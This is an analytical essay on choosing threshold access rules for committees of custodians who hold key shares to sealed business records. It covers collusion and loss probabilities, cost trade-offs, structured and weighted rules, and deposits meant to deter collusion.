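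The association had wanted a strict rule under which no two trustees could work out the result or anyone's vote on their own, according to its statement, which Gutmann (2025) copied to a mailing list in *When your security is too secure*. After the loss, it held the vote again from November 21 to December 20 (IACR, 2025). This time any two of the three trustees could decrypt, according to Schneier (2025) in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Yung resigned as a trustee, and the association promised a fixed procedure for looking after the keys, according to heise online's *WTF*.

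Some of Schneier's readers pointed out that two trustees could now do what the old rule had prevented. One suggested 3-of-5, which still takes three colluders and also survives two lost keys, but needs two more trustees. Software can also limit the choice of threshold. A guest and the hosts on Security Cryptography Whatever's *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025) noted that Helios had no built-in option for a threshold below the full committee. Like the IACR under its old rule, Norway's internet voting system needed every trustee, according to *Design of Distributed Voting Systems* (2017).

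Whether 2-of-3 was a better choice than 3-of-3 depends on how likely trustees are to collude, how likely they are to lose a key, and how bad each outcome would be. The two likelihoods can go into two short sums.

### The two sums

Let p be the chance that a custodian misbehaves, which here includes having its share stolen or extorted. Let q be the chance that a custodian is absent or refuses when someone makes a proper request. Assume for now that p and q are the same for every custodian, and that custodians fail independently of one another.

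In a 2-of-3 committee with p = 5%, the chance that custodians 1 and 2 misbehave while custodian 3 stays honest is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.2375%. There are three possible pairs, so the chance that exactly two custodians misbehave is 0.7125%. The chance that all three misbehave is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. Either case produces a wrongful opening, so the total risk is 0.725%.

For any committee, the same reasoning gives the chance that at least t of n custodians misbehave:

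Wrongful opening = sum, for k from t to n, of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k custodians out of n. A lost opening needs a blocking group, so that sum starts at n − t + 1:

Lost opening = sum, for k from n − t + 1 to n, of C(n, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

A 2-of-3 committee cannot open the records when two or more custodians are absent. If each custodian is independently absent with probability q = 10%, the chance is 2.7% that exactly two are absent (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) and 0.1% that all three are, for a total of 2.8%.

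The table uses p = 5% and q = 10% throughout. Both values are assumptions, because nobody has measured either for custodians of sealed records.

| Access rule | Wrongful opening | Lost opening |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 0.0125% | 27.1% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.725% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.116% | 0.86% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.0030% | 8.1% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.019% | 0.27% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.0033% | 0.089% |

On these inputs, the IACR's move from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 makes a lost opening about ten times less likely and a wrongful one 58 times more likely. The 3-of-5 rule the reader suggested makes both less likely than 2-of-3 does. Using nine custodians improves the results further, since a 5-of-9 rule is almost as hard to corrupt as 4-of-5 and loses an opening about 90 times less often.

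*On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design* (Eyal, 2021) uses a similar calculation to compare ways of combining the keys that protect cryptocurrency. Each key is safe, lost (nobody has it), leaked (the owner and an attacker both have it) or stolen (only the attacker has it). If each of three keys has a 5% chance of loss and a 5% chance of a leak, 2-of-3 is the best of the 18 possible rules, and it fails 1.45% of the time. It is also the best rule in many other cases where losses and leaks are about equally likely.

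Theft is the worst of these faults because it gives the attacker a key and takes it from the owner. When theft is the only danger, Eyal finds that four keys are no better than three, but five are. This matches the 2d + 1 rule for custodians who both leak their shares and refuse to act.

More custodians can help even if the new ones are less reliable. In one of Eyal's comparisons, every key has a 1% chance of theft. A set of seven keys, each with a 3% chance of loss, fails about a tenth as often as a set of three keys, each with a 1% chance of loss.

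### One cause that reaches several custodians

All of these gains assume that custodians fail independently. A single shared weakness can cancel most of them.

Suppose three custodians on a 3-of-5 committee use the same remote-support firm, and there is a 1% chance that someone at the firm copies all three of their shares, which is enough to open the records. In the other 99% of cases, the ordinary risk of 0.116% from the table still applies. The total risk is 1% + 0.99 × 0.116%, or about 1.1%, nearly ten times the ordinary risk.

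A larger committee reduces the risk from the shared firm only if the firm doesn't also serve the added custodians. In a 5-of-9 committee where the firm still serves three custodians, the thief needs two more shares from the remaining six. The chance of that is 3.3%, so the total risk is about 0.036%, which is 11 times the figure in the table but still small. If the firm serves all nine, however, the risk is just over 1%, hardly better than with five custodians.

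Absences work the same way. Multiplying three small chances of failure would have badly understated the danger for Basel-Stadt's three USB sticks, which were all the same model. For a 3-of-5 committee, any shared cause more likely than about 0.1% matters more than all the independent misbehaviour in the table combined. The inventory of common causes therefore comes first, and the arithmetic applies to the remaining risk.

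### Per request, per year and per key

The probability that a holder misbehaves, p, must cover a stated period, because shares can leak on any day of a key's life, whether or not there is a dispute. Absence matters only when someone asks to open the records, so q is the probability that a holder is absent for a given request.

If the shares never change, thieves can keep the ones they find and wait for more, so their chance of holding three of five grows roughly with the cube of the time. Suppose they have a 1% chance of getting any given share in any given year. The chance that they get three in one year is about 0.001%. After ten years, they have had a 9.6% chance of getting each share, and the chance that they hold three is 0.75%, more than 700 times the one-year risk.

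If the custodians replace their shares every year, the ten-year risk is only about 0.01%, some 75 times lower. (This helps against thieves but not against a custodian who stays corrupt and receives a new share every year.)

Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, find that the best threshold falls over time if owners and attackers both gradually lose access to keys, because an owner with fewer working keys is more likely to be locked out. If attackers gain access much faster than the owner loses it, the best threshold rises. A committee that keeps records for a decade could plan a review halfway through, when it will know how many custodians still respond. But it can't safely lower the threshold just because some custodians have vanished, since someone else may now hold their shares.

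The parties should also state the risk per key. A risk of 0.116% a year applies to a whole archive of ten thousand purchase orders at once, so it is more serious than it would sound for a single order.

Lost openings can also affect one record or all of them. Suppose that over its life a 3-of-5 committee receives 200 proper requests, each with a 0.86% chance of failing. If the failures happen because custodians are on holiday or ill, about two requests will fail, and the applicants can try again later. If they happen because custodians have destroyed their shares, there is a 0.86% chance that the whole archive is permanently lost and all 200 requests fail. The average number of failures is the same in both cases.

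The threshold calculation should include a separate estimate of how often a fraudulent request fools a custodian. If a forged court order has a 5% chance of fooling each custodian independently, it has a 0.116% chance of fooling at least three out of five. Someone who submits a hundred forgeries has an 11% chance of succeeding at least once. The true chances are probably higher, because a forgery good enough to fool one custodian will often fool the next. A committee should therefore limit repeated requests and tell all its members about each refusal.

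### Putting a cost on each harm

The best threshold depends on what each kind of failure would cost. Suppose the manufacturer seals its orders under a key held by five custodians, who replace their shares every year. If somebody wrongly opened the records, suppliers would learn the manufacturer's price limits, which it expects would cost it €2 million. It also expects two disputes a year in which the record would be worth €40,000 to whichever side is in the right. The table assumes p = 5% a year and q = 10% per request.

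| Access rule | Expected yearly loss from wrongful openings | Expected yearly loss from lost openings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | €45,185 | €37 | €45,222 |
| 3-of-5 | €2,316 | €685 | €3,001 |
| 4-of-5 | €60 | €6,517 | €6,577 |

3-of-5 is clearly the best of these, and it stays the best even if the cost estimates are far off. To see why, consider what changes when the threshold rises from t to t + 1. The higher threshold prevents a wrongful opening only when exactly t custodians misbehave. It causes a lost opening only when exactly t custodians respond. Dividing the second chance by the first gives the break-even point, so raising the threshold pays only if

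cost of wrongful openings ÷ cost of lost openings > ((1 − q)/p)ᵗ × (q/(1 − p))ⁿ⁻ᵗ

For five custodians, the right-hand side is 0.38 for the step from 2 to 3 and 65 for the step from 3 to 4. The manufacturer's ratio is €2 million to €80,000, or 25. 4-of-5 would be the better rule only if the manufacturer valued its secrets at more than €5 million. Each further step multiplies the break-even ratio by 171, so parties whose cost estimates differ by a factor of two will often still choose the same threshold.

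They may disagree by much more than that. The supplier loses nothing when someone reads the manufacturer's price limits, but it may lose €40,000 if it can't prove its case. If each firm considers only its own losses, the supplier will want a low threshold and the manufacturer a high one. The sum should include both firms' losses. Both have a reason to accept this, because each runs an agent whose record the other may need.

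If the shared support firm from the earlier example has a 1% chance a year of copying three of the five shares, the expected loss is about €23,000 with 3-of-5 and about €8,500 with 4-of-5, so the manufacturer should raise the threshold. The manufacturer would do better to get at least one of the three custodians to stop using the firm, and then reconsider the threshold. If all three stop, the expected loss with 3-of-5 returns to €3,001.

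Ray and Saraswathi also minimise an expected loss, but they describe the committee more simply, with the threshold as a fraction of the keys, τ = t/n. The owner has enough keys with probability 1 − aτ²/2 and the attacker with probability 1 − bτ²/2, where a and b set how fast each probability falls as the threshold rises. If both have enough keys, they race for the money and the owner loses it half the time. The best threshold is √((b − a)/(ab)). With their example values, a = 1 and b = 2.5, this is 0.77, between 2-of-3 and 4-of-5.

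The formula has drawbacks for sealed records. A record is no longer secret once an attacker reads it, even if the rightful parties can read it too, so there is no race and no half loss. The formula also treats 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 as the same rule, a simplification that Ray and Saraswathi acknowledge. With the inputs used here, 4-of-6 has a 0.0086% risk of wrongful opening and a 1.6% risk of loss, both well below the figures for 2-of-3.

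The two approaches even lead to opposite conclusions about how to set the threshold when the keys become safer. Ray and Saraswathi find that better protection against attackers justifies a higher threshold, and admit that this may seem counterintuitive. In the binomial sums, safer keys weaken the case for a higher threshold, because there are fewer wrongful openings for it to prevent. If p falls from 5% to 1%, the harm of a wrongful opening must be over eight times that of a lost one for 3-of-5 to beat 2-of-5, up from 0.38 times. Ray and Saraswathi get a different result because the curve they assumed makes each rise in the threshold more effective as protection improves. For custodians who fail independently, the binomial answer seems the better guide. Under both approaches, more reliable custodians justify a higher threshold.

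*Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* also assumes that the owner's chances are independent of the attacker's. In the paper's online discussion, a reader objected that they can't be, because both depend on the same keys. The authors conceded the point and left it to later work. The manufacturer's sum needs independence only between one custodian and another, because it calculates the two expected losses separately and then adds them.

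### Custodians who are often absent

Some committees will have absence rates above 10%, especially if they rely on small non-profits or university research groups. With q = 30%, the chance of a lost opening rises to 21.6% for 2-of-3, 16.3% for 3-of-5 and 47% for 4-of-5. For 2-of-5 it is only 3.1%.

If the two harms cost the same, the best rule for five custodians drops from 3-of-5 to 2-of-5. The manufacturer, whose secrets are worth 25 times as much as the disputes, should still choose 3-of-5, because the break-even ratio for requiring three custodians instead of two has risen only to 6.2. But its expected annual loss rises from about €3,000 to €15,400.

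More custodians would fix most of this. A 4-of-9 committee whose members behave the same way has a 0.064% risk of wrongful opening and a 2.5% risk of lost access, for an expected loss of €3,300. The four extra custodians save about €12,000 a year, so they are worth hiring at €2,000 each. If the nine are spread evenly over three countries, no state can reach the four needed to open the records.

The absolute number of colluders matters more than their fraction of the committee, so a threshold below half is not necessarily lax. In a very large committee with independent failures, both risks become negligible for any threshold between a fraction p and a fraction 1 − q of the members, or between 5% and 70% when p = 5% and q = 30%. If the two harms are equally bad, the best threshold for those values is near 30% of the members, compared with about 44% when q is 10%.

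Mouallem and Eyal (2023), in *Asynchronous Authentication*, reach a similar conclusion about logging in. They study systems that tell a user from an attacker by the credentials each can show, such as passwords and hardware keys. Adding a few easily lost credentials to a handful of good ones cuts the probability of failure by orders of magnitude, if the rule for combining them allows for the losses. An unreliable custodian can likewise be worth having, but only if the records can be opened without it.

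### Where p and q could come from

Choosing a threshold always involves some judgement about p and q, even if nobody writes it down. Mouallem and Eyal prove that in their setting no sensible rule beats another in every situation, so the choice must depend on which failures are likely. However, Eyal writes that studies of how often people lose or leak keys are "critically missing".

Designers therefore tend to assume values. In *Optimizing Failure Rates in Trustee-Based Recovery Systems*, Chang and Tsay (2025) choose the threshold for a group of trustees who help people recover lost keys. They assume that 0.1% of trustees are unavailable, but note that the true figure will be known only after deployment. At that rate, the risk that a 3-of-5 committee has too few members available to open the records is about one in 100 million. Assuming q = 10% instead, which is 100 times higher, raises the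 risk almost a million-fold, to one in 117.

The IACR's election history gives a rough estimate of q. *IACR 2010 Election Report* (Benaloh, Quisquater and Vaudenay, 2010) describes the association's first election on Helios, in which 475 members voted and the count succeeded. The 2024 election also succeeded, with 932 votes (IACR, 2024). If the association held one such election every year from 2010 to 2025, with three trustees each time and no earlier failure, then trustees lost one of 48 keys, or about 2%.

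One loss is very little evidence, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the loss rate runs from 0.05% to 11%. At a loss rate of 2%, a 2-of-3 committee would fail in about one election in 780, and at 11% in about one in 30. These trustees were also expert cryptographers who needed their keys for only weeks. A custodian who has to produce a share after eight years will probably do worse, though the custodian may have a contract, a backup and a fee.

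A committee can measure its own q more directly by sending test requests. Tests reveal lost shares and slow staff, but they can't show who would refuse in a real dispute between two companies.

Estimating p is much harder. Even if none of the IACR's 48 trustees ever misused a key, that record would be consistent with a p of up to 6%. Nobody can be sure that none did, because trustees who secretly decrypt a few ballots leave no trace on the result. Court cases and disciplinary records of notaries or trust companies include only people who were caught, mostly for taking money rather than selling secrets.

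Insurance prices may help a little in estimating how likely staff are to leak records. If an insurer charges €1,000 a year for €100,000 of cover against dishonest staff, it presumably expects to pay out less than once in a hundred years. That figure leaves out leaks that clients never discover, because they don't claim for them.

The parties don't need to agree on exact values for p and q. They can work out how far each would have to move before a different threshold became better, and then agree only that the true value lies within that range. For the manufacturer, with q at 10%, 3-of-5 is the best rule for five custodians whenever p is between about 0.6% and 7%. With p at 5%, it is the best for any q from 6% to well over half.

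People who can't agree even on a range of probabilities can instead decide how many failures the committee must survive. *SafetyPin* (2020) takes this approach in its design for encrypted phone backups, which relies on a large group of hardware modules. It sets the fraction of modules that an attacker may compromise, for example one in sixteen, separately from the fraction that may break down. A committee for sealed records could likewise be designed to withstand the corruption of any two custodians and the absence of any other two, but somebody still has to judge whether two is enough.

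### Collusion as a decision

A custodian chooses whether to sell a share, unlike a disk that fails by chance. The choice depends on what the record is worth to a buyer, what the custodian expects the others to do, and how likely the custodian is to get caught. A fixed probability p leaves out these factors, so the estimated risk of collusion can be far off.

Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody wants the manufacturer's records, and every custodian is honest. In the tenth year, a rich competitor approaches all the custodians, and each has a 50% chance of accepting. Over the ten years, each custodian misbehaves 5% of the time on average, as in the table. But in the tenth year the chance that at least three of five accept is 50%, so the yearly risk for a 3-of-5 committee averages 5% instead of 0.116%. A 5-of-9 committee has the same 5% risk, about 1,500 times the figure in the table.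 The competitor is a common cause of the custodians' misbehavior, and in this example adding custodians while requiring only a bare majority does not reduce the risk.

The threshold can also affect whether a custodian agrees to sell its share. A custodian that knows a buyer needs four accomplices may expect one of them to talk, and so refuse an offer it would accept if the buyer needed only two. In that case p falls as t rises, and the sums understate the value of a high threshold. If a company keeps adding valuable records under the same key, p may rise from year to year even if the custodians stay the same.

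The binomial sums are therefore most reliable for accidents and for thefts from one custodian at a time. For bribery, it makes more sense to ask who might want the records, how many custodians that person could approach, and how much it would cost to bribe t of them. This is closer to the approach in *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (2019), which treats collusion as a strategy that people choose if they gain from it.

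## Rules that require particular kinds of custodian, not just a number

Suppose a 3-of-5 committee consists of the manufacturer, a court's registry and three trustees, two of which the manufacturer pays. If the record would hurt the manufacturer's case, the manufacturer and those two trustees can keep it sealed by withholding their shares, which leaves only two of the three needed to open it. The supplier trusts the registry far more than it trusts the manufacturer, but under a simple threshold the registry's share has the same weight as the manufacturer's.

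Alpos (2023), in *Distributed Protocols with Threshold and General Trust Assumptions*, raises the same objection to computer networks designed only around the number of failures. A count treats all the parties as identical, so designers can't use what they know about which ones tend to fail together. In one example, 16 machines are spread over four locations and four operating systems. A rule that uses this information can survive the loss of one location and every machine running one operating system, up to seven machines, whereas a plain count survives only five. The figures don't carry over to sealed records, because those machines have to reach agreement while some of them send false messages, which is harder than combining partial decryptions, but a committee can also use what it knows about which custodians are likely to fail together.

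### What a rule can require

An access rule can be any list of groups that may open a record, as long as adding a custodian to one of these groups never prevents the group from opening it. Cryptographers call such rules monotone. The restriction doesn't matter in practice, since a group can always ignore an extra share.

Weighted rules give some custodians more shares than others. Shamir proposed this in 1979 for organisations in which senior people have more authority. *Verifiable Weighted Secret Sharing* (Shehata, Han and Thyagarajan, 2025) describes the usual method, which treats a party of weight 3 as three imaginary parties with one share each. It also proposes a more efficient method for blockchains with many participants of unequal weight, but a committee of seven has little need for it.

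Compartmented rules require a certain number of custodians from each group. In *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, Simmons (1990) gives the example of a treaty under which two members of a Russian team and two members of an American team must agree before anyone can act. If only one Russian agrees, no one can act, no matter how many Americans agree.

Hierarchical rules rank the custodians. Simmons imagines a bank vault that either two vice-presidents or three senior tellers can open. One vice-president and two tellers should be able to open it too, because a vice-president can stand in for a teller. *Hash function based secret sharing scheme designs* (2011) compares Simmons's version with a stricter one that Tamir Tassa proposed later, in which a group has to meet the requirement at every level instead of at any one level. For example, a group might need three custodians in total, including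 at least one public body.

In 1987, Ito, Saito and Nishizeki showed how to split a secret under any monotone rule, though a custodian might need a very large number of shares. In *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions* (1990), Benaloh and Leichter gave a simpler method, which is to write the rule as a formula made of "and", "or" and "at least t of these", then split the secret one step of the formula at a time.

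### Two trustees and one public body

Suppose the committee has three trustees (a trust company, an audit firm and a university archive) and two public bodies (a court registry and a regulator). The parties want every opening to require two trustees and one public body. With the same small numbers as before (a private key of 7 and arithmetic modulo 11), a dealer can build this rule in three steps.

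1. Split the key into two random parts that add up to 7, say 3 for the trustees and 4 for the public bodies.
2. Share the trustees' part by Shamir's method with a threshold of two. The line 3 + 5x gives the trustees 8, 2 and 7.
3. Give the public bodies' part, 4, to both the registry and the regulator.

If the trust company and the archive combine their shares, 8 and 7, they recover the trustees' part, 3. Adding the registry's 4 gives the key. The three trustees alone can learn only that their part is 3, which leaves every key from 0 to 10 equally likely. The two public bodies and one trustee together also learn nothing about the key.

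The custodians can open a record without rebuilding the key. In the earlier ElGamal example, the encrypted record key came with the number 8, and the mask that hid the record key was 12. Working modulo 23, the trust company raises 8 to the power of its share and gets 4, and the archive does the same and gets 12. Combining these results with the earlier weights, 7 and 5, gives 4⁷ × 12⁵ = 6. The registry computes 8⁴ = 2. Multiplying 6 by 2 gives the mask, 12.

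The committee can also create its key without a dealer. The trustees generate one key jointly and the public bodies generate another, and the product of the two public keys is the committee's public key. In this example, the product is 2³ × 2⁴, or 13 modulo 23, as before. Each group must prove that it knows its own part, for the same reason that individual custodians must.

Nesting creates some extra work. The registry and the regulator hold the same number, so their partial decryptions are identical. Each should therefore sign what it sends to show who helped. The trustees can replace their shares without involving anyone else, but if the public bodies change their number from 4 to 6, the trustees' part has to fall from 3 to 1 to keep the key the same.

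People already use nested sharing to back up cryptocurrency wallets. The SLIP-0039 standard splits a master secret among groups and then splits each group's part among its members. The *Reference implementation of SLIP-0039* gives an example with three groups, which need 2 of 3, 2 of 5 and 4 of 5 members, and all three groups must take part. Recovery rebuilds the secret in one place, which threshold decryption avoids.

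### Comparison with 3-of-5

Both rules require at least three custodians to open records. Five custodians can form ten groups of three, and 3-of-5 lets any of them open records. The nested rule excludes the group of all three trustees and the three groups with one trustee and both public bodies. Any four custodians can open records under either rule.

The table uses the same chances of misbehaviour (5%) and absence (10%) as before, and the same costs to the manufacturer. The last column adds a 1% annual chance that a support firm copies the shares of all three trustees.

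| Access rule | Wrongful opening | Lost opening | Expected yearly loss | Expected yearly loss with the shared firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 0.116% | 0.86% | €3,001 | €22,978 |
| Any three, including a public body | 0.105% | 1.6% | €3,359 | €5,288 |
| Two trustees and one public body | 0.071% | 3.8% | €4,431 | €6,367 |
| 4-of-5 | 0.0030% | 8.1% | €6,577 | €8,526 |

The figures for the nested rule come from multiplying the probabilities for the two groups. At least two of the three trustees misbehave with probability 0.725%, and at least one of the two public bodies misbehaves with probability 9.75%, so both happen with probability 0.071%. An opening succeeds if at least two trustees respond (97.2%) and at least one public body responds (99%), which leaves a 3.8% chance of failure.

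If all five custodians fail independently, the nested rule is a poor choice for the manufacturer, because it cuts the risk of a wrongful opening by about two fifths but makes a lost opening more than four times as likely. The rule is worth having when the trustees might fail together, because trustees alone can never open a record, even if someone bribes or hacks all of them.

Even then, the manufacturer would do better with the looser rule of any three custodians, including a public body. This rule also stops the trustees from opening records alone, and it loses fewer than half as many openings as the nested rule. The nested rule makes sense if the parties also worry that one government could obtain both public bodies' shares. Under the looser rule, that government would need only one dishonest trustee, and there is a 14% chance that at least one of the three is dishonest. Under the nested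 rule, it would need two, and the chance that at least two are dishonest is 0.725%.

Neither rule helps much when the same cause affects custodians of both kinds. If the support firm serves two trustees and the regulator, it can open every record under any of the first three rules in the table.

### Listing who can open and who can block

The parties can check any rule by listing the minimal groups that can open a record and the minimal groups that can block every opening. A group is minimal if removing any one member would leave the rest unable to do this.

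You can list the opening groups by working outward from the innermost parts of the formula. "Two of three trustees" gives three pairs, and "one of two public bodies" gives two single custodians. An "and" joins every group on one side to every group on the other, which here gives six groups of three. An "or" combines the two lists. The last step is to delete any group that contains another group on the list.

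Swapping "and" with "or" throughout the formula, and replacing every t-of-n with (n − t + 1)-of-n, gives the rule for which groups can block an opening. The nested rule becomes "two of three trustees, or both public bodies", so the smallest blocking groups are the three possible pairs of trustees and the pair of public bodies. Under 3-of-5, it takes three custodians to block an opening.

A group of custodians can block every opening exactly when the custodians outside it can't open a record. *On the Composition of Secret Sharing Schemes Related to Codes* (2012) calls the collection of all such groups the dual of the access rule. The parties can also use the dual to catch mistakes, since every group that can open a record must share at least one member with every group that can block an opening.

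The same fact explains why the public bodies can block openings. If the trustees can't open a record without the public bodies, the public bodies can always stop an opening by refusing together. Under any rule for a committee with only two kinds of custodian, each kind can either open records without the other or be blocked by it.

The parties should also use the lists, rather than a count of custodians, to decide which custodians can be in the same state. No state should be able to reach a whole opening group or a whole blocking group. Under 3-of-5, a state can safely have any two custodians. Under the nested rule, it can have one trustee and one public body, but not two trustees or both public bodies. Three states are still enough if the first has the trust company and the registry, the second has the audit firm and the regulator, and the third has the archive. The parties can check shared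 owners, cloud hosts and insurers against the same lists.

### Compulsory shares

Suppose the parties trust the court enough to leave out the regulator and require the registry's share for every opening, along with shares from two of the three trustees. The risk of a wrongful opening falls to 0.036%, half the figure for the nested rule. But the risk of a lost opening rises to 12.5%, mostly because the registry is absent for one request in ten.

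The registry is now a blocking group by itself, so it can veto an opening simply by answering late. If it permanently loses its share, even by accident, nobody can open any record sealed under the key. The IACR lost its votes this way when one trustee lost a key. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the parties could replace the missing share while the other custodians still had theirs.

A compulsory share gives its holder a veto over opening the record, which is especially dangerous when the holder is the operator. Parties may see the share as a harmless extra safeguard because its holder can't necessarily open anything alone. A manufacturer that operates an agent might reasonably say that nobody should read its record without its consent, but a record that can't be opened without the manufacturer's consent is of little use against the manufacturer. If the operator has a share at all, it should never be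 compulsory.

Giving a second body a copy of the compulsory share removes the single veto. If the regulator holds a copy of the registry's share, the result is the nested rule, with a 3.8% risk of lost openings. Someone could then steal that share from two places instead of one, so the risk of a wrongful opening rises from 0.036% to 0.071%. A backup that the registry keeps for itself would leave its veto in place, just as the copies kept by Clipper's escrow agents left theirs.

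### Weight is not power

Giving the most trusted custodian a heavier share does not necessarily give it more influence. A custodian's influence depends on which groups it can bring up to the threshold, and that can change abruptly when the threshold changes. Suppose a court has weight 3 and two trustees have weight 2 each. At a threshold of 4, any two of the three can open the records, so the court has no more influence than either trustee. At a threshold of 5, the court and either trustee can open the records, but the two trustees cannot open them without the court.

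| Total weight needed | Smallest groups that can open | What the court's extra weight achieves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The court alone, or both trustees | The court can open every record alone |
| 4 | Any two custodians | Nothing |
| 5 | The court and either trustee | The court has a veto |
| 6 or 7 | All three custodians | Nothing, since everyone has a veto |

Governments have made this mistake with votes. From 1958 to 1973, the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community gave France, Germany and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A qualified majority required 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other members in favour had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because all their weights were even.

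*Power Indices and minimal winning Coalitions* (2008) lists the smallest winning groups as the three large countries together, or any two of them with both Belgium and the Netherlands. Luxembourg is in none of these groups, so it had no power. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) says that Brams and Affuso were probably the first academics to show this, in 1976, after the weights had already changed. A custodian in Luxembourg's position would reassure a supplier who saw its name on the committee, but its share could never affect whether the records were opened.

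A common measure of power, the Banzhaf index, counts how often one member's decision settles the outcome. In 1965 John Banzhaf used it to show that the weighted votes on a county board in New York were unfair, as Macmillan's *Suggested Readings* notes. On a committee of five, the other four custodians can divide into helpers and refusers in 16 ways. Under 3-of-5, each custodian settles the outcome in six of them. Under the nested rule, a trustee still settles it in six, but a public body does so in only four, because the other public body can replace it. Requiring a public body therefore gives the two public bodies power as a pair and makes each of them weaker alone. (The index treats all 16 ways as equally likely, so it says little about custodians who usually act together.)

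Weights are useful when they allow the right groups to open the records. Suppose each public body has weight 3, each trustee has weight 2, and an opening needs 7. The three trustees together have only 6, as do the two public bodies, but any three custodians that include a public body have at least 7. This is the looser rule in the comparison above. The parties can build it with ordinary 7-of-12 software by giving each public body three shares and each trustee two.

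Weights can't produce the nested rule, however. Two trustees and a public body would have to outweigh three trustees, so a public body would have to weigh more than a trustee. They would also have to outweigh one trustee and two public bodies, which requires the opposite. Benaloh and Leichter proved that some rules can't be expressed by any system of weights. Their example, in which either A and B together or C and D together can recover the secret, fails for a similar reason.

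### When a plain count is better

Computing time is rarely a reason to avoid a more complicated rule. Alpos tested several such rules and found that most operations were little or no slower. Recovering a secret took up to twice as long with the more general method, but a committee that opens a few records a year won't notice.

A rule that requires particular kinds of custodian is harder for everyone to understand than a simple count. cryptobern's *Consensus Beyond Thresholds* describes an organisation of 16 members in four overlapping areas. Three areas must approve each decision, each through its senior member and two of its four junior members. This rule has 792 smallest approving groups. A plain majority of nine out of 16 has 11,440, but anyone can check it by counting to nine. To check the layered rule, people need to know each member's rank and areas, and they may easily overlook that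 some junior members count in two areas.

The software for these rules is also more likely to contain mistakes. *Thetacrypt* (2025) offers ready-made versions of the main kinds of threshold scheme, but Alpos found in 2023 that nobody had yet worked out, in a real system, how administrators should specify more general rules. A committee that needs custom code for its rule has to pay to have that code reviewed, and fewer outsiders will be able to review it.

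A structured rule also depends on labels that can go out of date. If the government takes over the trust company, the committee has a third public body that still counts as a trustee. The government could then open records with help from only one real trustee. The parties would have to notice the change and replace the custodian or the rule.

Before adopting such a rule, the parties should check whether choosing different custodians would give the same protection. If they replace one of the three trustees on the 3-of-5 committee with an arbitration institution, and treat it as a separate kind, the committee has two trustees, two public bodies and one arbitration institution. No kind can then open or block records by itself. The risk of a lost opening stays at 0.86%, and a supplier can check the arrangement by counting the names. A structured rule is worth the added complexity mainly when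 the parties can't find a third kind of custodian, or when they want a particular group to have a veto and accept that the group may use it.

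## Making collusion unprofitable and provable

Custodians can open a record for a bribe as easily as for a court order. The parties can try to make collusion unprofitable by requiring a deposit that a custodian forfeits if someone shows that it colluded. They need to know how much the custodians could earn by colluding to set the amount. Proof of collusion, which they need to collect the deposit, is much harder to get.

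### Why collusion leaves no trace

Suppose a competitor has a copy of the manufacturer's encrypted record and pays three members of a 3-of-5 committee to open it. The three send the competitor their partial decryptions by encrypted chat. The other two custodians hear nothing, and the manufacturer can't tell that anyone has read its price limit. *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) points out that the owner of a secret can't establish that such collusion took place, let alone prove it to a judge. *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem) calls the bribe a "risk-free profit".

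Even a leaked share is poor evidence of who leaked it. In the earlier 2-of-3 example, the shares were 10, 2 and 5 modulo 11, all on the line 7 + 3x. Custodians 1 and 3 can work out the line from their own shares, and then calculate that custodian 2's share is 2. If they sell the shares 2 and 5, one of the two implicates custodian 2, who is innocent. If they sell the private key itself, 7, it doesn't identify any custodian. Boneh and colleagues note that the same is true of most threshold schemes in use.

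Colluders can defeat an obvious remedy that Dziembowski and colleagues consider, in which whoever deals the shares signs each one so that a leaked share shows who passed it on. They can remove the signature before sending the share. They can also use multiparty computation, which lets several people compute a result from private inputs without showing the inputs to each other. The colluders then learn what the record says, but none of them ever holds another's share.

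### What a deposit has to cover

A deposit deters colluders if they stand to lose at least as much as they could gain. The gain is easy to underestimate, because custodians who collude once may sell something that keeps working. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When One Leak Pays Forever*, prove that a penalty deters a group exactly when it is at least as large as the value of everything that one leak opens. If the leak opens the records of several periods, the condition is

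penalty ≥ v₀ + δv₁ + δ²v₂ + …

Here v₀ is what buyers would pay for the current period's records, v₁ is what they would pay for the next period's, and so on. The factor δ, which is at most 1, reduces the value of later income. The sum includes only the periods that the leak opens. The group can choose when to leak, so the penalty has to cover the sum at its largest.

Suppose the manufacturer starts using its agent for much larger deals, and three members of its 3-of-5 committee could sell the record of one deal for €300,000. If discovery is certain, a deposit of €100,000 from each custodian is enough. If the committee's key covers 200 such records, the three could earn €60 million, so each deposit has to be €20 million. If colluders expect to be caught only one time in four, the penalty has to be four times as large.

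| Records that one leak opens | Gain for three colluders | Penalty each if discovery is certain | Penalty each if discovery has a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €300,000 | €100,000 | €400,000 |
| 10 | €3 million | €1 million | €4 million |
| 200 | €60 million | €20 million | €80 million |

The table assumes that all three colluders pay. If the evidence identifies only one of them, that custodian's penalty has to cover the whole gain, because the three can agree beforehand to compensate whoever gets caught.

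Lin and colleagues give an example with a leak worth $50,000 per period and a discount of 5% per period. The penalty has to be $50,000 if the leaked key works for one period, about $185,000 if it works for four, and $1 million if it works forever. A $500,000 fine with a 40% chance of discovery is worth $200,000 as a deterrent. That is just enough for the four-period key and only a fifth of what the permanent key requires.

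The penalty also has to cover the most valuable leak, which may be worth far more than a typical one. Lin and colleagues use data on 196,691 attacks in which traders on the Ethereum blockchain profited from seeing other people's transactions early. The median profit was $24 and the largest was $20,084, more than 800 times as much. The manufacturer's records may be similarly uneven in value, with one merger negotiation among hundreds of orders for bolts.

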